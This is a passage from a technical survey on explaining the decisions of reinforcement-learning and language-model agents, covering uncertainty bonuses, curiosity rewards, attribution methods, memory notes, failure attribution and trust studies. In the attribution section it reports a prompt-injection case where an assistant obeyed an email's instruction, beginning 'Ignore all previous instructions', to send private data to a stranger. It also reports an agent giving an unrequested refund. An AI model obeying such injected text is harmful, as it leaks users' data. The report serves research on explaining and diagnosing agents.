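The agent chooses the second action because of its uncertainty, since it would choose the first if β were 0 or any other value below one third. Its choice depends on the difference in uncertainty between the two actions, not on the overall amount. In the last row, the agent is equally uncertain about both actions and chooses as it would with no uncertainty.

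A bonus, however large, causes a choice only if the agent would have chosen differently without it. If the second action had a Q-value of 1.1, its bonus would still be 0.2, but the agent would choose it for any β ≥ 0. An explanation that reports only the size of the bonus does not distinguish these cases.

O'Donoghue and colleagues use a different rule, a form of Thompson sampling. The agent scores each action as Q + ζ√u, where ζ is a random number drawn separately for each action and equally likely to be negative or positive, so uncertainty can make the agent either try an action or avoid it. To find out which happened, a researcher has to keep the same random draws and set u to zero.

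DEVOTE trains two policies, which allows an approximate version of the test with β = 0. One policy maximises the average value estimate, and the other adds the uncertainty bonus. If they choose different actions in the same state, the bonus is probably the reason. But they are separate networks, and one may have learned less well. The comparison also leaves out the bonus's earlier effects, because the policy with the bonus collected the experience from which both learned.

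If an engineer deploys the policy without the bonus, u can't cause any of the agent's actions, even if a screen displays u at every step. The agent may still gather information. The corridor agent reads the sign without a bonus because knowing which side the prize is on raises its expected return. State uncertainty affects this choice through the Q-values.

Uncertainty about the environment itself can also affect an agent's actions. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) explain in *VariBAD* that a policy that balances exploration and exploitation optimally has to take this uncertainty into account when it chooses an action. An agent can also learn to explore from ordinary rewards, so seeing it explore doesn't show that it has a bonus for exploring. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained a transformer on repeated tasks without any explicit incentive to explore.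 In one test, the agent had to find the best of three options with unknown average rewards, and it did better than both ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. It didn't learn to explore when its context was too short.

### What "it was curious" explains

Some programs reward an agent for gathering information instead of adding a bonus at the moment of choice. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared several such rewards in small grid worlds, including rewards for novelty (visiting rarely seen states), information gain, and empowerment (the degree to which the agent's actions determine what happens next).

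In one type of world, where walls moved at random, the agent that sought information fixed on those walls and stayed near the starting area. It saw a great variety of images but rarely visited the goal. The agent that sought empowerment kept moving around the same world.

This behaviour follows from how the program calculated information gain. The agent had a world model, a network that predicts what it will encounter next. Its reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its estimate of the situation after seeing the next image and its prediction beforehand. Suppose a wall moves left or right with equal probability. Even a perfect model can only predict 0.5 for each direction. When the image shows which way the wall went, the estimate for that direction rises to 1, and the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The agent gets this reward every time the wall moves, although it has nothing more to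 learn about how the wall behaves.

A better measure of learning compares the model before and after an observation, because that difference shrinks as the model improves. Mantiuk and colleagues used a measure of this kind, information gain, to reward a simpler agent that counted transitions in a table. This agent discovered more of its world than agents with the other rewards, but it also kept trying to predict where it would slide on slippery ice and often slid into lava. Adding a reward for empowerment gave a better balance between discoveries and deaths.

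"It was curious" correctly explains the agent's behaviour at the walls if it means that a reward for information gain led to that behaviour, which the comparison with other rewards supports. But most listeners would wrongly take it to mean that the agent was there to learn something. The agent's reward treated inherent uncertainty as epistemic. A more useful explanation would be that the agent was rewarded for transitions it could not predict and would never be able to predict.

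An engineer can check which case applies by letting the agent keep observing the same thing. If the reward fades, there was something to learn. Schmitt and colleagues describe the corresponding error for a bonus applied when the agent chooses an action. If the bonus depends on the spread of returns instead of uncertainty about the value, the agent keeps selecting the action with the noisiest return.

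The repair also depends on whether the incentive is applied when the agent chooses an action or is part of the reward used in training. Setting β to 0 can change the next action, but removing a reward for information gain, like any change of reward, affects a trained network only after further training.

### EXPOSURE

An estimate such as u measures how uncertain an agent is, but it doesn't show which parts of the agent's observation raise or lower that uncertainty. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to attribute the uncertainty to those parts. Calculating Shapley values requires outputs for incomplete observations, and the usual way to get these is to train a second network to imitate the agent. The explanation then describes the second network rather than the agent.

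EXPOSURE instead trains one network both to act and to handle missing features. The network has three parts:

1. An encoder receives an observation with any set of features masked, together with a record of which ones are missing. It outputs a belief, in the form of a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z.
2. A Q-head takes z and predicts the average and the variance of the return for each action.
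3. A decoder takes z and the visible features and predicts the masked ones.

During training, the program draws past steps from storage and masks random features. It trains the encoder to produce similar beliefs from the masked and full observations, and the decoder to restore the missing features. The Q-head learns the average return as usual, from the reward and its own estimate for the next observation. It learns the variance similarly, from the squared error at the present step plus the variance it predicts for the next. When the agent acts, it uses the full observation and takes the action with the highest average return.

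The explanation starts from the law of total variance. If G is the return after action a, O the full observation and C the set of visible features, then

Var(G | C, a) = Var(Q(O, a) | C) + E[Var(G | O, a) | C]

The first term on the right, the observational uncertainty, measures how much the expected return varies across the full observations that fit the visible features. The second, the inherent uncertainty, is the average variance that would remain if all features became visible. To estimate the observational part, the program uses the decoder to fill in the missing features many times and calculates how much Q varies across the completed observations.

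### The variance of a left turn

In the corridor, suppose the agent is at the junction and the remembered side of the lamp is hidden. A left turn then returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Revealing the lamp's side would change the expected return to 0.8 or 0.2. These two values lie 0.3 on either side of their average, so the observational part is 0.3² = 0.09. In both cases the return would still have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is the inherent part:

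0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16

Now suppose the sign also counts as a feature, as if it were lit and the agent could read it without a penalty. With everything visible, the expected return of a left turn is exactly 1 or 0, so no variance remains and the split becomes 0.25 + 0. The corridor, the lamp and the prize are the same as before, so "inherent" describes the variance that remains given a chosen set of observations, not a fixed property of the world.

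Farhadyar and colleagues also measure the entropy of the belief, which is how uncertain the agent is about the masked features themselves. A feature's share, in each case, is its average contribution to reducing the uncertainty, so a positive share means that seeing the feature makes the agent more certain. With the lit sign, the values are:

| Visible features | Observational variance | Inherent variance | Belief entropy, bits |
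|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 | 0 | 1.72 |
| lamp | 0.16 | 0 | 0.72 |
| sign | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lamp's share** | 0.045 | 0 | 0.86 |
| **Sign's share** | 0.205 | 0 | 0.86 |

The sign accounts for most of the reduction in variance, because the agent can predict the return from it. The lamp and the sign contribute equally to the change in the agent's belief, because each reveals as much about the hidden state as the other does. A feature can therefore reveal much about the hidden state without making the agent much surer of its reward.

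A feature can also contribute to the inherent part, by revealing how much randomness remains. Suppose the sign is dark again and lamps come in two equally common colours, with green lamps right 95% of the time and red ones 65%. An agent that knows the lamp showed left but not its colour faces an average inherent variance of 0.1375. Learning that the lamp is green lowers this to 0.0475, so the colour contributes 0.09, while learning that it is red raises it to 0.2275, a contribution of −0.09.

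None of this is epistemic uncertainty, because a perfectly trained agent would have the same observational uncertainty if the lamp were hidden. Observational uncertainty is always zero when the agent acts, since no features are masked then, so its shares describe how certain the agent would be with less information.

### Tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper

Farhadyar and colleagues tested EXPOSURE on tic-tac-toe and on Minesweeper with a 4 × 4 board and three mines. Both games are small enough that exact Shapley values can be calculated. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent either moved at random or played nearly perfectly, with an occasional random move. They compared EXPOSURE with two other methods. One trained a separate network to imitate an ordinary agent on masked boards. The other trained an agent directly on masked boards, but that agent formed no belief.

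The measure was the rank correlation between estimated and exact shares, which is 1 when a method puts all the squares of a board in the right order. The table compares EXPOSURE with the better rival in each case, averaged over three training runs:

| Game | Expected return, EXPOSURE | Expected return, best rival | Inherent part, EXPOSURE | Inherent part, best rival | Belief, EXPOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
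| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Minesweeper | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

EXPOSURE was also best on the observational part in all three settings. Its correlation was 0.64 against the random opponent but only 0.42 against the strong one, where the better of the other two methods scored 0.23. A correlation of 0.42 leaves many squares in the wrong order, so a user could not rely on the map's details. The other two methods had no estimate of the belief's entropy.

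The agent played about as well as its rivals in tic-tac-toe. In Minesweeper it won 75.5% of games, compared with 49.5% for a rival and 87.9% for optimal play. Farhadyar and colleagues checked whether EXPOSURE's explanations were more accurate only because its Q-values were better. They recalculated every method's averages over real boards that matched the visible squares, and the methods' correlations then differed by at most 0.06. This suggests the advantage comes mainly from how EXPOSURE handles missing features.

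In Minesweeper, the only source of randomness is the mines' positions, which stay hidden even when the agent sees its full observation. The uncertainty that EXPOSURE reports as inherent is therefore state uncertainty, because a player who could see under the squares would have none.

Farhadyar and colleagues state three limits. First, the method leaves out epistemic uncertainty, so it can't show that an agent has had too little training. Second, the correlations test the order of the shares, not whether the beliefs and variances are calibrated. The exact shares use each agent's own predictions for the full board, so an agent whose variances were all double the correct values could still get a perfect score. Third, larger observations would need a faster approximation, such as FastSVERL, and faithfulness tests that don't need exact values.

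A more basic limit is that EXPOSURE explains what makes its agent certain or uncertain, but not why it acted. The agent selects its action by expected return alone, as if β were 0, so changing the predicted variance would not change any action. Farhadyar and colleagues begin with the example of two actions that have the same expected return, one risky and one safe. Their agent could report the difference in risk, but would not use it to choose between them.

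### Experiments that alter an agent's uncertainty

Few experiments appear to have changed an agent's uncertainty and measured its actions. The clearest one uses an agent whose equations are known.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies bandits, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. In the version studied, the averages drift over time and the agent sees only noisy rewards. Both drift and noise make the agent more uncertain, but they have opposite effects on the value of exploring. Piray proves that, for the same present uncertainty, the value of trying an arm never falls as its drift increases and never rises as its noise increases. This is because drift keeps giving the agent something new to learn about the arm, while noise reduces how much it learns from each try.

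Ignoring the difference between drift and noise can be worse than not exploring. In one simulation, four arms differed only in their noise. An agent that never deliberately explored earned 84.5 units less reward than the best choices would have. The shortfall was 104.8 for Thompson sampling and 100.1 for a method that gives every uncertain arm a bonus. It was 74.0 for Piray's rule, which separates drift from noise. The explanation "it explored because it was uncertain" is therefore incomplete even when it is true, because whether exploring made sense depends on the source of the uncertainty.

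Piray then altered how the agent infers the two sources. One version could not update its estimate of the noise, so it attributed almost all of the scatter in its rewards to drift. It explored the noisy arms 2.6 times as often as the intact agent did. The agent's estimate therefore has a causal effect on its choices, but the alteration also changed how fast the agent learned from each reward, so it didn't change uncertainty alone. The agent also follows an explicit formula, so the result doesn't show how a trained network would behave.

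In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) intervened inside the neural network of their agent, the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent read the results of its earlier choices as text and then pressed one of two buttons. After a few tries, it tended to settle on one button without enough evidence to justify a preference, even when both had the same average reward.

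The researchers recorded the network's internal activity before each choice and subtracted the average for that run. They averaged the results, giving more weight to moments when the choice was more random. Adding this average to the activity in a middle layer made the agent switch between buttons much more. Adding the same numbers in shuffled order did not, so the effect depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. With the unshuffled average added, the model's written reasoning also contained more words such as "uncertainty" and "variance".

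Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly represents and uses uncertainty about its decisions. The intervention shows that something in that direction affects the choice. But they derived the direction from the randomness of the model's actions, which is not the same as epistemic uncertainty. Since that randomness fell quickly during each run, the direction may also encode how early in the run the model is.

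*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports a related intervention that strengthened, weakened or switched off activity correlated with uncertainty in Llama 3.1 70B. Stronger settings increasingly disrupted the model's ability to do its task. When an intervention damages the agent this much, we can't attribute a change in its actions to uncertainty.

None of these experiments used a deep network trained by reinforcement learning to do its task. The corridor with coloured lamps suggests how such an experiment could work. With a penalty of 0.3 for reading the sign, the best agent turns at once after a green lamp and reads the sign after a red one. A researcher could take two walks on which the lamp showed left, one with a green lamp and one with a red, and swap the agent's recurrent states just before the junction. The remembered side would stay the same, and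 only the remembered reliability of the lamp would change. If the agent then read the sign on the green-lamp walk, its certainty had been a cause of its turning at once.

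## Agents built on language models, whose memory is text

When an agent's memory is text, a researcher can change only its certainty about the lamp by editing a number in that text. With a recurrent network, the researcher has to find two recurrent states that differ only in that certainty.

### One text for everything

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text before it. To turn the model into an agent, a program gives it a task, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Most agents also write out their reasoning, called a thought, before they act. Many have a store of notes about earlier tasks, and the program adds relevant notes to the text. Each action therefore depends on a single text that contains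 the user's request, the results of earlier actions, any retrieved notes and the agent's own thoughts.

In a text version of the corridor, the record might read: "The lamp showed left. Lamps are right 80% of the time. Reading the sign reduces the reward by 0.3." An experimenter can change "left" to "right" to switch the remembered side, or change 80% to 65% to lower only the stated reliability. If the agent reads the sign instead of turning left after the second edit, its action depended on the stated reliability.

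Researchers often build such agents by prompting a model with instructions, without training it further on the task. The argument that an agent's actions usually serve its reward is then much weaker, because the task's reward never shaped the policy.

### Agentic attribution

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, trace an action to parts of this text. One of their examples is a customer-service agent that issues a refund when the user has only asked about a late parcel. The cause is a stored memory of high ratings for earlier refunds. Their method, agentic attribution, has four steps:

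1. Divide the record into components, each containing one observation or one action, and label each as user, thought, tool, observation or memory.
2. Reveal the components in order. After each one, compute the log-probability that the model would now write the final action: ψᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i).
3. Score each component by its gain, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.
4. Within the highest-scoring components, score each sentence by adding two quantities. The "drop" is the fall in log-probability when the sentence is removed. The "hold" is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the whole text up to that point.

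With invented probabilities for the text corridor, the gains are:

| Component revealed | Probability of "turn left" | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| User: instructions | 0.05 | – |
| Observation: "The lamp showed left" | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Thought: "I'll turn left at the junction" | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Observation: "You are at the junction" | 0.90 | 1.10 |

These gains use only the order in which things happened, whereas a Shapley value would average over all orders. This is sensible for an agent, whose past has only one order. It also means that a second message saying "the lamp showed left" would be assigned almost no gain, although it would have been enough without the first.

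The sentence score has an odd property. If L is the log-probability of the action, drop plus hold is

[L(all) − L(all without s)] + [L(s) − L(all)] = L(s) − L(all without s)

The term for the whole text cancels, so the score compares a sentence alone with the rest of the text alone. Neither is the text the agent had when it acted.

L also covers every word of the action, so a component that supplies a name or number the action repeats will get a large gain, even if the agent had already decided on that kind of action. In one case study, an agent answers questions about a memo, and one of the highest-scoring sentences gives the combination of a safe. The agent needed that sentence to write the combination, but this doesn't explain why it chose to answer.

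Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight records from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using prompting alone. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each final action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct 93.75% of the time. Two other methods, one of which removes one sentence at a time, scored 81.25%. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may be only two cases.

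The annotators could read the record but could not observe what the network used, so their agreement shows only that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. Annotators did not check the component scores, which appear only in case studies. In one case that is convincing even without this check, a user asked an assistant to read an email that contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger, and the assistant obeyed the instruction. The method picked out the email and the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions".

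A less clear case is a financial assistant that recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself received the highest score, and Qian and colleagues conclude that this one success was the main cause of the recommendation. A direct test would change the report so that the laptop lost money, then let the assistant continue from there.

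### What deletion leaves behind

It matters that the agent continues from the point of the edit, not from the end of the finished record. Suppose the corridor agent reads that the lamp showed left and writes, "The lamp showed left, so I'll turn left." Deleting the observation from the finished record may not change the action, because the thought repeats it. Deleting only the thought may not change the action either. The action is again overdetermined, but here one of the two sufficient causes produced the other.

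If the researcher deletes the lamp sentence and has the agent regenerate everything after it, the new thought won't mention left, and the agent may go and read the sign. Deleting the sentence while keeping all later text fixed measures only its direct contribution. Regenerating the later text also includes the sentence's influence through that text, which is usually needed to learn whether a memory led to a refund. Qian and colleagues avoid the repetition by cutting the text off at the end of the component. Their sentence scores then describe how likely the final action would have been at an earlier moment, when the agent did something else.

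Deleting text from the agent's memory can also leave an answer without its question, or a reference to a missing note. The model may respond to the unnatural text this creates, as an image network may respond to a black patch. Replacing "left" with "right" keeps the text natural, much as swapping two recurrent states keeps the states natural.

### Testing a note at the decision it came from

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, add a note instead of deleting one. Their system, Anchor, uses two Qwen models that they prompt and never train. The agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, and look for products in WebShop, a simulated online store. The test runs as follows:

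1. After a task, the model picks up to five important steps, judges whether each was good or bad, and writes a short note about it for future use.
2. The program restores the exact text the agent had before that step and makes a second copy with the note added.
3. It computes the probabilities of the same list of actions under both texts, P and P′.
4. It measures the size of the change and checks its direction. A note about a good step should make that step more likely, and a note about a bad step should make it less likely or make the agent prefer another.

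The size of the change from P to P′ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½D(P‖P̄) + ½D(P′‖P̄), where P̄ is the average of the two distributions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit. Anchor requires 0.05 bits for a note about a good step and 0.12 bits for a note about a bad one. If two actions are equally likely, raising the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.75 gives 0.049 bits, just below the lower threshold. The probability of a bad action would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.13 to reach the higher threshold.

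Most of the 2,785 notes from ALFWorld barely changed the probabilities of the agent's steps. Some of the others made the good steps they described less likely or the mistakes they described more likely, so a note that reads like sound advice can still mislead the agent.

The amount of probability a note moves between actions doesn't determine whether the note helps or hurts. Yin and colleagues prove that a note can change the expected return of a decision by at most Bα, where α is the probability the note moves from some actions to others and B is the gap between the best and worst Q-values. In the corridor with a penalty of 0.3, the Q-values are 0.8 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.7 for the third action, so B is 0.6. Moving 0.1 of probability from right to left raises the expected return by 0.06, and the reverse move lowers it by the same amount.

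Selecting notes by direction made a large difference on 402 new ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3.5-27B:

| Notes kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| none | 61.2% |
| all | 73.4% |
| those with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |

This is the most direct test of a single text memory here, because the rest of the text is identical in both copies. However, in ALFWorld the program scores only the first token of each action, so a note that changes "take the apple" to "take the mug" appears to have no effect. The copy without the note also has no guidance paragraph in its place, so some of the change could come from having any advice at all. Comparing against an irrelevant note of the same length would test for this.

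The agent also wrote each note after the step being tested, so the test shows how the note would have affected the agent's action at that step but can't explain why the agent acted as it did. Explaining a later action would require repeating the comparison at that decision.

### Rewriting a memory before acting on it

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the agent in *MemHarness* by reinforcement learning. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learned the required format from a few hundred examples. It then received a reward of 10 for each completed task, plus a small bonus for correct format. When the agent retrieves old notes, it compares the current situation with the one each note came from. It then either writes new guidance or rejects the notes, and it chooses its action using the guidance without the original notes.

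To test whether the rewriting responds to the situation, the researchers had a strong language model make a minimal edit to the agent's current situation so that the retrieved note no longer applied. They did this 1,000 times and recorded what happened to the note:

| | Passed on unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld, edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
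| WebShop, original | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop, edited | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The edits had a modest effect. In ALFWorld, the agent still passed on more than a third of the notes unchanged after an edit designed to make them useless. The edits changed what the agent observed but not its memory, and Wu and colleagues measured only the guidance, so the test doesn't show whether any action would have changed.

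Their other comparisons do measure success. In ALFWorld, the complete agent solved 85.2% of tasks. It solved 83.0% with its memory switched off and 79.6% with the original notes pasted in without rewriting. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without memory solved 76.4%. Most of the improvement over that agent therefore remains without the notes, which suggests that training with them changed the weights. The evidence about unfamiliar rooms is weaker, because the paper reports identical scores for the memoryless agent there and in the main test, across all six categories.

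### Thoughts that announce an action

An agent's written thoughts may explain its action, because they are part of the text from which the model generates the action and can therefore cause it. But two corridor agents could both write "The lamp showed left, so I'll turn left" when only one of them uses that sentence to choose its turn. If a researcher changes the thought to "so I'll turn right", that agent turns right, while the other still turns left, following the observation of the lamp earlier in the text.

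A high attribution score doesn't distinguish the two. In the case of the expensive chair, the agent's own text recalling the laptop also scored highly. A thought that ends in "so I'll recommend the chair" makes the recommendation nearly certain, regardless of what had determined the choice before the agent wrote it.

A thought can also shape the action and still omit another cause of it. The refunding agent might write that the parcel is late and the customer deserves compensation, without mentioning the ratings. A researcher could test for this by removing the memory of the ratings and having the agent write its thoughts and action again. If the agent no longer gives the refund, the ratings were a cause that its original thoughts left out.

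MemHarness offers some evidence that intermediate text affects what an agent does, at least on average. When Wu and colleagues had an untrained copy of the base model write the guidance and left the acting model unchanged, the success rate fell from 85.2% to 77.7% in ALFWorld and from 75.6% to 71.8% in WebShop. These results don't show that the guidance is a true account of the agent's reasons.

Nothing in the training favours thoughts that accurately describe why the agent acted. The algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so thoughts that precede success become more likely whether or not they describe what produced the action. The format bonus rewards the agent for writing exactly one thought per step, regardless of the thought's accuracy.

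### Finding the step that went wrong

When an agent fails a task, engineers often want to know which step caused the failure. Failure attribution usually defines the root cause as the earliest step at which correcting the action and rerunning everything after it would have led to success. Because this definition depends on whether the outcome would have changed, a sensible action can count as the root cause, such as following the lamp on a walk when the lamp was wrong.

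In some tasks a program can carry out the correction. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) restores the situation before a failed action and tries up to four small changes to the action. If a database query for people aged at least 18 uses "> 18", the program tries "≥ 18" and checks the result. It stores the correction with the conditions under which it applies, because the same change would be wrong in a query for people strictly over 18.

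When rerunning an agent is impractical, researchers look for the faulty step in the record of its run. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a language model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, distinguish root-cause steps from others. The failed runs came from teams of agents that their developers had prompted but not trained. The hidden states came from a separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, which read the records afterwards, so they can't show what was happening inside the agents that made the mistakes.

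Root-cause steps were poorly separated from other steps. The table covers two sets of runs from the Who&When benchmark, one from a team that people designed and one from teams that a program assembled. Similarity is the average cosine between the root-cause step and the other steps of its run. The silhouette index is near 1 when root causes and other steps form distinct groups and near 0 when they overlap.

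| Representation of a step | Similarity, designed team | Silhouette, designed team | Similarity, assembled teams | Silhouette, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Last layer, average over tokens | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Last layer, final token | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| After ReCast's training | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ReCast's results suggest that the information is present in the model's hidden states but hard to extract. The method takes hidden states from several layers of the same frozen model and adds a measure of how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. It then trains a small transformer on failed runs with labelled root causes. Training separates the representations of root-cause steps from those of other steps and teaches the transformer to rank the labelled step first.

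ReCast ranked the right step first in 45.4% of runs by the assembled teams and 33.3% of runs by the designed team, compared with 39.8% and 24.1% for the best rival and 16.4% and 5.8% for random guessing. An engineer who trusted ReCast's first choice would still look in the wrong place more than half the time. When Jin and colleagues replaced the transformer with a network that scores each step separately, without access to later steps, overall accuracy fell only from 41.6% to 40.5%, which is within the variation between training runs. This suggests that ReCast identifies mistakes mostly by how they look and makes little use of their consequences.

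ReCast's training labels are also judgements. Three language models read each failed run and named the step they blamed for the failure. A majority decided 1,112 of the 1,496 cases, and people reviewed the other 384. The benchmark Who&When Pro has more reliable labels, because its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. ReCast scored 91.4% on this benchmark after training on other runs from it. However, those runs are much shorter, averaging about six steps, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

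Correctly identifying the root cause of a failure shows only where the agent made its mistake. Explaining why the agent made it also requires the text the agent had at that step and tests of which parts of that text its action depended on.

### Confidence and the decision to ask

An agent that can ask the user a question, check a source or decline to act faces the same choice as the corridor agent at the sign. Its confidence could mean the probability it gives to its preferred action, a pattern in its internal activity, or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" in its thoughts. These can conflict, and we can't tell from a request for help which of them, if any, led to it.

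The text corridor allows a test in two stages. With a penalty of 0.1, the researcher first changes the lamp's stated reliability from 80% to 95% and checks whether the agent stops reading the sign. The researcher then records how the model's internal activity differs between the two texts, and adds that difference to the activity while the stated reliability is still 80%. If the agent now turns at once, and still turns the way the lamp showed, its internal confidence has changed its decision to check. The second stage resembles Rahn and colleagues' steering of a button-pressing agent, except that the added difference comes from a change in the stated reliability.

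In some systems, the language model only partly controls whether the agent consults memory. Anchor's settings include a rule for skipping retrieval, with thresholds for confidence, entropy and a margin. If the program computes these from the action probabilities, as the terms suggest, then it is designed so that confidence affects whether the agent skips retrieval. In Pu and colleagues' system, the language model stays fixed, and a separate network trained by reinforcement learning chooses between the stored corrections and using none. It picks the option it predicts will bring the most reward after penalties for tokens and failed attempts. An explanation of why the agent ignored a correction would have to start with that network's predictions.

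MemHarness lets the language model decide when to retrieve a note, and in ALFWorld its agent settled on two or three retrievals per task. The agent may retrieve notes even when it is sure of its next action, because its format bonus also rewards retrieving between one and five times per task. The whole bonus is at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success, but the algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and rescales the differences in their rewards. If all eight succeed, only the bonus distinguishes them, so training favours the attempts that earned it.

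## Trust: whether explanations help people judge an agent

Anyone who works with an agent has to decide when to act on its choices and when to overrule them. Trust is the willingness to rely on the agent, and it is warranted when a person's reliance matches the agent's competence. This match has to hold case by case, because a person can rely on the agent as often as it is right and still follow it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent recommends the correct turn on 80% of walks, and a person follows it on a random 80% and turns the other way on the rest. That person is right on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of walks, and would do better by always following the agent.

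### From an explanation to warranted trust

The argument that explanations produce warranted trust has four steps:

1. The explanation is faithful to what produced the action.
2. The person understands it.
3. The person can then predict better what the agent will do and where it will fail.
4. The person relies on the agent more where it does well and less where it does badly.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. In the study of action influence models, for example, causal explanations helped people predict the agent's actions but did not significantly change their trust.

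Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the network. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if the second model matched the network completely, the network would no longer be a black box and would need no such explanation. If the two differ, they argue, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. This is a serious problem for imitations of a whole policy, but an explanation of one action can be true without reproducing the network, for example if it is based on swapping recurrent states.

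People can rely on a system because its performance has been verified, without understanding it. An explanation therefore has to help them judge the agent better than its track record alone does. A track record shows that the agent is right on 80% of walks, but not which ones. An explanation adds something if it helps a person distinguish the walks the agent gets right from those it gets wrong.

### Testing people instead of asking them

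Researchers often measure explanations by asking people whether they found them clear, satisfying or trustworthy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. They propose these measures instead:

| Measure | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
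|---|---|---|
| Next action | whether people predict the agent's next action or actions | can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Goal | whether people pick out the goal the agent was trained for | needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | whether people predict what the agent will try to reach next | no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | whether people know what change in the situation would change the action | finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
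| Joint task | how well a person and an agent do together | they may succeed without the explanation |
| Conflict | how often they get in each other's way | difficult to measure |
| Time | how long people take | very noisy |

The first four measures test the third step of the argument. Researchers can't use them to test an explanation that contains the answer to the question. Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a complement, since people who feel sure of a false belief may be worse off than people with no explanation. They also recommend that every study include a condition without explanations, to show how well people do by guessing or from the situation alone.

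### Four explanations of Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, applied the second of these measures to Ms. Pacman, where the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts for a while. They trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

- eating dots
- eating energy pills and ghosts
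- surviving for as long as possible
- losing a life as quickly as possible

The last goal tested whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense from a human point of view, as a developer looking for faults might have to.

The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Each question showed a game situation and an explanation of one agent's decision in it. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent had and rated their confidence. Afterwards, they rated how well each method had helped them understand the agent's goal.

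| Explanation | Correct goal | Confident or very confident answers | Felt understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

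Random guessing would identify the agent's goal 25% of the time. Only with the video did participants do better than that for all four goals, with accuracy from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The chart of expected rewards worked well only for losing a life (50.5%), which participants could recognise from the sign because it was the only goal with negative rewards. The sentence about the next action scored 46.5% for survival, but participants chose survival unusually often whatever the agent's goal was. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal may differ from those that influence the network.

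Participants were often overconfident. Across all methods, they were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were correct, compared with 31% of the less confident ones. When participants were very confident, accuracy rose to 60% with the video but fell to 21% with the sentence about the next action. Participants felt they understood these two explanations about equally well, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants felt they understood an explanation and how accurate their answers were.

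SARFA is meant to explain the next action, and its low score does not show that it fails at that. The video succeeded, but it showed the agent playing, so participants may have recognised the goal from the agent's behaviour without learning what produced that behaviour. The study had no condition without explanations. The closest was the sentence about the next action, and only the video clearly outperformed it. Some participants said that the task or the explanations had confused them, so the poor result may come partly from the second step, understanding, and might improve with better presentation.

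### Showing people the world an agent expected

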